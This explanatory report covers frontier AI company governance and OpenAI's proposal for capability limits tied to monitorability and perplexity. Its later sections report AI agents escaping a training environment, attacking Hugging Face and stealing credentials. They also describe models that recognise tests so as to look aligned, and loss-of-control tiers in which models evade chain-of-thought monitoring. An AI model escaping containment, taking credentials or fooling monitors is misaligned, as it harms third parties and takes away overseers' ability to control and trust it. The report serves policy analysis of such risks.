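# How Frontier AI Developers Are Governed, and OpenAI's Approach to Overseeing Superintelligence

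## Who controls a frontier AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; Microsoft; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Each has owners, directors and executives. Some have also set up bodies that most businesses lack, such as a nonprofit that controls the company, a trust that chooses directors, or a committee that can hold back a product on safety grounds. Whether any of these people or bodies could stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model depends partly on company law and partly on how much the parties depend on one another.

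The founders' fears about AI explain much of the extra governance structure. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI’s Social Purpose?*, quotes a 2015 email to Musk from Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Any harm from such a system would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the company that built it, and ordinary company law gives them almost no say. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all three start from the view that AI matters too much to society to leave to corporate incentives alone, but concluded that all three end up favouring financial interest.

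Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the ablest people at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems drive the development of their own more capable successors, which raises the worry that capabilities would grow faster than anyone could test them. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking levels of model capability to required safeguards, and a capability threshold is a level at which the rules require further safeguards or a halt. For instance, a company might write that once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, nobody outside the company gets access until tests show that its filters block such requests. Someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the tests were good enough, and company law determines whom that person answers to.

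### Shareholders, directors and executives

OpenAI and many other large American companies are Delaware corporations, in which shareholders, directors and executives share power. Shareholders own the stock and elect the directors, normally once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. The directors form a board, and the code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the business under the board's management or direction. The board hires and fires the executives, who run the company day to day. Shareholders can usually remove directors by majority vote, with or without a reason.

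The authority to run a company belongs to its board rather than its shareholders, and every American state has a rule to this effect, according to Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks. A shareholder who thinks a new model is dangerous cannot order the company to withhold it. She can vote for other directors, sell her shares or, in narrow circumstances, sue. The board could give the order, but boards leave most decisions to executives, and a company need not specify which ones must go to the directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked the law scholar Kevin Frazier who makes the final decision at Anthropic on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement in the company's prospectus to defer to the board.

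Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms usually require board seats and preferred shares, which pay out before other shares, in return for investing in young technology companies. Together these investors often hold most of the votes, so they choose the chief executive and approve the budget. Fan and Nguyen treat OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as departures from this pattern, motivated partly by safety concerns.

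Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the organisation they serve. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, explains both parts. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for oneself, and it rules out breaking the law to make a profit. Care means becoming properly informed before making a decision, though a court will find a breach only if directors were grossly negligent. Courts also apply the business judgment rule, a presumption in the board's favour. If most directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith, judges will not second-guess the board's decision, even if it turned out badly.

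This deference very likely protects a board from its shareholders if it delays a model for six months because it fears a catastrophe that would bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation. It very likely also protects a board that sees the same evidence and releases the model. But an ordinary board cannot comfortably sacrifice the company's value for the good of outsiders and say so. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case about Meta, the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that, by default, directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular firm, not to any wider interests those shareholders may have in the rest of the economy. According to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025), the court suggested that a company wanting broader duties could choose another legal form or write different terms into its charter.

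### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

The sale of Twitter in 2022 shows how fiduciary duties can limit the power of an ordinary corporation's directors to choose its owner. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Musk's offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties. On his account, this would have been true even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. Under a Delaware doctrine from a 1986 case, *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for its stockholders.

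A nonprofit escapes that pressure because it has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its mission, and nobody may take a share of its surplus. It can still own a business, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. Enforcement is the weak point, because a nonprofit has no owners to complain. The job typically falls to state attorneys general, whom Tallarita describes as too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. But Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, written while OpenAI's restructuring was still under negotiation, noted that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue the nonprofit to make it run OpenAI's business in line with its charitable mission.

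A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit stated in its charter as well as shareholders' financial interests. Delaware has offered the form since 2013, and 41 states plus the District of Columbia now have some version of it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires directors to balance these interests with those of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. The few publicly traded PBCs, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so there is little experience of how the form works in companies this large.

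If a PBC neglects its stated benefit, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a company on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. An ordinary Delaware corporation has no such minimum for shareholders who sue on its behalf. The public cannot enforce the requirement, even though it is supposed to benefit, because the statute expressly denies that directors owe anyone a duty based on that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a product can still sue for negligence, as with any company, but PBC status adds nothing to the claim.

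The two thresholds are far apart for companies as large as the AI developers. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it joined the stock market in November (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the roughly 24,100 shares needed to bring a suit cost about $2 million, which a wealthy individual or a modest fund could afford. Without the stock exchange rule, plaintiffs would have needed 2% of the whole company, and 2% of the newly sold shares alone cost almost $1.9 billion. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* put OpenAI's value at over $500 billion in early 2026, when its shares were not publicly traded, so 2% of the company was worth more than $10 billion. Microsoft, with about 27% of the stock, could have met that threshold alone.

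Winning a case is also harder than getting into court. A PBC director satisfies the duty to balance by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. The Delaware Court of Chancery first applied this safe harbour on July 29, 2026, in a case that Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco summarise in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private PBC short of capital had borrowed from two existing investors on terms that could lift their stake from roughly 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the directors who negotiated the deal had not properly checked the market for a better one. The judge dismissed the claims. He held that PBC directors cannot follow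 *Revlon* and simply aim for the best price, and that the plaintiffs had challenged only the financial side of a decision that also had to weigh other interests.

So the PBC form worked for those directors roughly as its designers intended. It would probably protect a board that turned down money for the sake of safety, but it would give about the same protection to a board that did the opposite. The *Tech Policy Press* article notes that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose. And since the July ruling was the first on PBC directors' duties, no Delaware court had yet decided a case in which shareholders accused a PBC of neglecting its public benefit. The law does require a PBC to report to its stockholders, at least every two years, on how it is promoting that benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the report need not be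 public unless the charter or bylaws require it.

### How one share can outvote a million

If the law leaves directors this much room, it matters a great deal who elects them. In *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) found that the PBC form requires a social purpose but otherwise leaves control with shareholders much as the ordinary corporate form does. To move control elsewhere, a company has to change the rights attached to its shares.

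A share class is a category of stock with its own voting and economic rights. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a charter can give a class full, limited or no voting power, as well as the right to elect particular directors. For example, a company might have a five-member board, a million ordinary shares and one special share. Under its charter, the special share pays no dividend but lets its holder elect three directors. The ordinary shareholders elect the other two, so they cannot choose a majority even if they all vote the same way. They also cannot remove the other three without cause, because only the class that elected those directors can do that. The holder of the special share therefore controls the board but gains nothing when profits rise. This arrangement lasts only as long as the charter provides for it, so the rules for amending the charter matter as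 much as the share.

Founders more often use a cruder device, shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 900,000 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders hold another 100,000 shares with ten votes each. The founders own a tenth of the company but cast a million of the 1.9 million votes, about 53%. In *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023), a Delaware Court of Chancery judge observed that if a company also issues stock with no votes, insiders can keep control however little of it they own. Anthropic uses both devices. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted five classes of common stock in the company's filing, only one of them for sale. The founders keep 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust holds a single share that gives it a say over most of the board.

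### Four questions for any check on a company

Boards, trusts, committees and outside inspectors have very different legal forms, but asking the same questions about each helps to compare them. What can the body see? What can it stop? Whom does it depend on for money, appointments and staff? Who can enforce its decision if the company refuses to comply?

Bank examiners are a useful everyday example of oversight. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, can inspect a national bank's books and question its staff, and at the largest banks they work on the premises all year. The agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and can go to a federal court if the bank ignores the order. Although the agency's money comes mostly from fees on the banks, a bank cannot refuse to pay or choose a friendlier examiner, and the president appoints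 the head of the agency. A consultant hired by the bank to read the same books may see just as much, and may well be more perceptive, but cannot order the bank to stop anything and loses the contract when the bank tires of the advice.

The board of an ordinary company has broad power, but it has limited information and depends on others. It can block almost any decision and fire the chief executive. It learns about the company mainly from executives, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on their reports in good faith. Directors depend on shareholders for their seats. The board also depends on employees, which company law barely addresses. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal authority to fire Altman. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, by Fan and Nguyen's account. Within five days he was chief executive again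 under a largely new board, although no court had overruled the directors.

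## OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a short statement asking all frontier developers to accept limits on how far AI may surpass people. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed it with OpenAI. They believe AI should empower people and leave them in control, and they see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they are not asking for a moratorium. But they also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They think every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

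The statement contains two principles. One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they move past each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing and why, including by reading its written reasoning.

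If developers adopted this proposal, they would agree on a capability threshold. Before exceeding it, a company would have to show that people could still tell what its models were doing. If the evidence was poor, the company would have to stay below the threshold and work on monitoring. Otherwise, it could continue to the next threshold, where it would be asked for further safeguards.

### The argument for shared limits

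Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, and that a company that holds back while others do not will fall behind. They conclude that the limits must apply to everyone.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the central claim about control, that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Alignment is the work of getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had divided it into two parts in an essay that September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). In his terms, goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal people set it, and value alignment is whether it holds to broader principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict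 or its situation is new.

A finance ministry could ask an aligned superintelligent system to design its taxes and get honest, excellent advice, with reasons that run to thousands of pages no official can follow. Officials would approve each budget because the last one worked. After ten years the ministry would still have the legal power to refuse, but nobody there could tell whether a reason for refusing was good.

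A perfectly aligned system might notice the problem and keep its advice simple enough to check, but someone would have to know that it was perfectly aligned. Pachocki admits that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models extend what they learn in training to new situations. He describes two main training methods, both with known weaknesses. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written specification, which works well on average but depends on training having covered enough kinds of situation. They can also steer a model towards the well-behaved patterns in the text it learned from, but intensive training afterwards can teach it to distort good-sounding reasoning to reach a goal. So people might lose control simply because alignment was imperfect and nobody could tell.

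In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, the software designer Andrew O'Shei (2026) attacked an earlier post by Altman on X, calling it incoherent to assume that people can build superintelligence and stay in control of it. The later statement partly answers this, since a limit is meant to keep people from building what they cannot control. A limit on capability would not address his other point, that people are already giving up choices under economic pressure. Developers who refuse AI coding tools, he writes, lose their jobs to colleagues who use them.

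A model could stay below a limit on general capability and still be far better at hacking than any sensible limit would allow. Pachocki stresses that AI doesn't have to exceed every human ability to be very dangerous, only enough of them, and he describes models as becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems.

OpenAI cites its own experience as evidence that a cautious company falls behind. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and it describes the pause in its statement as "a real competitive cost". The pause surely set OpenAI back somewhat, but Constantin's account of the statement contains no estimate of how much, and the evidence comes from a company that wants its rivals to share the burden.

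A developer could still slow down alone despite the disadvantage. In his September essay, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers had shared safety bars. Three days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made a similar promise in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). But developers can also use the fear of falling behind to justify racing. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, and any rival could give the same reason.

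A joint slowdown would require developers to agree to it, and competitors who agree to hold back their products risk antitrust suits. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Within days OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

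Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit may well fail, because discussing safety is not the same as agreeing to restrict output. But a numerical cap on the quality of anyone's product looks more like what antitrust law forbids than the September conversations did.

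Yildirim also describes a widespread suspicion that the companies have ulterior motives. A cap would not obviously favour the leaders, since it would give slower rivals time to catch up. The expense of proving safeguards could keep small companies out, but Lehane wants the federal requirements he supports to apply only to the few well-funded frontier laboratories. Lehane also expects models from around the world, including open models that anyone can download, to approach today's frontier. A pact among a few American companies would not bind the developers of those models, which is a good reason to want law and international standards as well.

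### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitorability is a natural place for the first threshold because OpenAI relies on it heavily. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, producing a text called a chain of thought. During training, OpenAI rewards the results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text, where people or other AI systems can find them. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main aim was to avoid any pressure to clean up the reasoning, though the company also wanted to stop others from using it to train copies.

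Pachocki also reports that this tool is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, software tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has made them much smarter even without written reasoning. In a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the situation alarming and singled out the lack of monitorability in Astra, the OpenAI model that Pachocki was discussing.

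A strict test at the first threshold might therefore hold back models that OpenAI already has. That would make the threshold a real constraint, but it also gives the company a reason to prefer a lenient test.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher doubts that careful pacing will be enough. The researcher argues that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so experiments reveal less and less about what they would do unobserved, and models will seem aligned even when they are not. If this is right, a developer could pass a monitorability test because its model recognised the test and behaved well. Pachocki hopes to supplement the chain of thought with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity, which might be harder to fool. He describes this as ongoing research, not as a method good enough to decide whether a company may proceed.

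### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit also needs a unit of measurement. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that Amodei had called for a slower pace without settling how to measure it. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The measure is unrelated to the AI search company Perplexity. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their statement, which describes perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

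A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score the model, one looks up the probability that it gave to the token that really came next. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a text, each a single token, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives the cube root of 64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest and best possible score. A cap on intelligence would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

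OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, also known as cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The average for the three words is ln 4, or about 1.39. With logarithms to base 2, it is exactly 2 bits per word. An ideal code uses one bit for a word with probability 1/2, two bits for one with probability 1/4 and three bits for one with probability 1/8, so the whole text takes six bits. Better predictions make the file smaller, which helps to explain why Pachocki treats predicting text and compressing it as equivalent.

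OpenAI tested its models on a collection of its own internal source code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. These gains multiply over the length of a text, so a model at 0.76 gives the correct 100-token text more than three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

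Perplexity is an attractive measure because developers can compute it during training, so a limit could take effect before a model is finished. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a cap on computing power would miss, as well as increases in computing power. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, called it a natural metric to track and to build limits around, in a comment included in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Perplexity also suits the concern about monitoring, because it tracks what a model has learned to do without writing out its reasoning, which nobody can check by reading a chain of thought.

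However, a limit on perplexity would miss many gains in capability, because perplexity measures only pretraining. It does not fall when a model uses chain-of-thought reasoning, gets better tools, or runs as a team of a thousand copies. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, although they are almost three years apart and OpenAI taught its models to reason in that time. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

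Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because perplexity depends on how each company's software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same text an overall probability of 1/64, but one company's software splits it into three tokens and the other's splits it into two. The first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 8, although they predicted the text equally well. Measuring per character instead of per token fixes this, but the companies would still need a suitable text to test on. Rivals cannot run their models on OpenAI's private code, and if OpenAI shared it, they could train on it and invalidate the test. It would probably be fairest for an outside body to keep a secret text and run every company's models on it.

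Even OpenAI's scores for its own models are open to some doubt. The company acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

Nobody can yet tell from a score how dangerous a model is, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A regulator who set the floor at 0.70 would be guessing what a model could do at 0.71. OpenAI also wants limits relative to human ability, but a score of 0.76 can't be converted into a multiple of human ability.

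For now, perplexity seems more useful as a warning sign than as a limit. A sudden drop would be a good reason to test a model thoroughly before training it further. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their perplexity scores as well, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same family. He says Anthropic prefers to test models' capabilities directly but has not named a concrete alternative.

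### From the 2018 Charter to shared limits

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave a different answer to the danger of a race. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

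OpenAI's promise to give up the race and help a rival seems to stand formally, since the Charter containing it was still on the company's website in June 2026. However, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer set of principles dated April 26, leaves the promise out and lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest it comes to the promise is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Working with a rival is a much smaller step than giving up the race to help it. Altman also undertook to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the Charter, so readers cannot tell from his text whether the promise still counts. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*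 (2026) described a shift from safety and long-term risk towards questions of economics and power.

Even at its strongest, the promise let OpenAI decide whether the rival was safety-conscious, whether it was close to success and what helping it would involve. Pachocki judged in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On that view, OpenAI could easily say that no rival qualified, and the Charter gives nobody the job of overruling it.

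The 2026 proposal would require less of OpenAI and more of other developers, since all of them would slow down together and none would have to stop competing. The idea was not entirely new. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international agency for superintelligence and said the public should democratically set the limits on such systems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported. Altman and Pachocki returned to the subject of control in June 2026, in a note quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. In August Altman told a podcaster that people should "deeply control the future", though he was worried about a few companies controlling AI rather than about nobody controlling it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices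 fears that control of AI could be centered in …* (2026).

Pachocki's September 6 essay came much closer to a policy. He expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. But he found racing forward regardless of the risks absurd. He wanted developers to steer their increasingly automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and to coordinate slowdowns when confidence in safety fell short. He argued that company safety frameworks should evolve into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

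Lehane added two commitments on OpenAI's behalf. The company should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and it should meet a safety bar even if doing so slows the growth of capabilities. The September texts are more definite about enforcement than the November statement, since Pachocki listed possible enforcers and Lehane asked Congress for mandatory rules. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that developers kept to the limits.

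### The November dispute over human control

The statement came after a public dispute. Early in November, Altman wrote on X that people must never cede control to superintelligence, and that OpenAI opposed any future in which people only perform tasks that AI systems choose to reward. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

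Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

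The three leaders' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. None publicly proposed that AI should rule, and all sell systems to which customers delegate decisions. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it becomes hard to apply as the tasks grow. A hospital that lets a model choose drug doses has delegated a task, and its doctors can take the decision back. If the hospital then stops training doctors to set doses, it keeps the right to switch the model off but can no longer exercise it safely, even though nobody decided to surrender control. The November 30 statement limits how capable AI may become, but it would not prevent this kind of dependence on a model well below the limit.

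### The missing numbers, test, timetable and judge

In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits" (Downes, 2026). He is right for now, because a limit has no effect until it has a number. OpenAI has already reached a log-perplexity below 0.8, so a first limit at 0.80 would restrict models it already has, while one at 0.70 would leave it room for another large improvement. Limits that can be loosened also need a rule for loosening them, or developers could relax each one as they approached it.

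The standard for passing is just as unsettled. An examiner might plant 100 sabotage attempts in a model's work and count how many the monitors catch, but the developers would have to agree on whether 90 is enough or 99 are needed. They would also have to agree on what happens after a failure. If a company is only barred from releasing a model, it can still use it internally, including to build the next one, which it could not do if it had to stop training.

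The statement sets no dates, though Pachocki thinks it conceivable that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining will arrive as soon as 2027. Before then, rival companies would have to negotiate a common measure, a first limit and a test, with an antitrust suit hanging over their talks, or wait for a government to impose them.

Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not say who would make that decision, who would judge whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limits. Until someone outside the companies has the authority to judge those safeguards, developers will mostly judge their own. Lehane acknowledged in September that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the risks of their models.

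## Written safety rules and who applies them

Most of the rules that frontier developers set for themselves are in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of these frameworks and found that all three set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards fall short. The companies also expected to revise their rules as they learned more. A framework is essentially a procedure for reaching a decision, as OpenAI's rules on biological weapons illustrate.

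### From a threat to a decision

The procedure starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harms that include single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One such threat is that a model could help someone with only basic technical training make a known pathogen.

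OpenAI then chooses a capability threshold. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff evaluate the model with tests that approximate this ability, which might include asking it why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Poor scores can help to rule the threshold out, but a real novice might still fail with help from a model that scores well. So OpenAI also considers outside experts' opinions and the results of red-teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. It treats each result as a lower bound, since better prompts or software tools may reveal more ability later.

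If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI has sometimes added them when it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, OpenAI records why, along with any foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. It publishes its assessments when a model launches, and it decides every six months whether the records for its most capable models need updating.

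Neither "meaningful" nor "acceptable" has a numerical threshold, so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI follows two frameworks. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023, and its current version from April 2025. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three risks, which are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, evaluates the models. It reports to the company's leadership and to the Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

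In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year. In August, the company promised a revision. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, found that the company had not updated the framework for 17 months. The text still described OpenAI as it was before its October 2025 restructuring.

OpenAI published the newer Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The main differences are these:

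| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | OpenAI stops developing a model further once it reaches Critical capability | OpenAI does not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
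| Internal use | Covers models that OpenAI uses internally | Covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines threat models, threshold crossings and whether safeguards suffice | Makes recommendations and can propose amendments |

Under the newer text, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests that OpenAI would otherwise withhold approval, but it is much weaker than a promise to stop development.

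The difference on internal use matters because models can do harm before release, and a rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company had tried out internally. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed, and the company paused access.

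The newer framework goes further in one respect, because it includes tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI defines as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model in the first tier completes complex tasks less well than an expert and deceives people only in narrow situations, when prompted. A model in the second tier is roughly as capable as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its chain of thought. A model in the third tier surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

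These tiers are the closest OpenAI's existing rules come to the monitorability threshold it proposed in November, but they have two serious weaknesses. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement, and attaches no specific safeguard to any of them. A model in the third tier would also be very hard to identify, because its defining ability is to defeat the monitoring a tester would use to find it.

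OpenAI's lawyers oversee amendments to the newer framework. They present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", wording that does not require either body's approval. OpenAI publishes these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The Preparedness Framework had its first real test at the Critical level in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part and stole internal credentials. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests was unnecessary. The monitors that read models' chains of thought were not running on these tests.

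Astra, a model still in development, had no part in the attack. But on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

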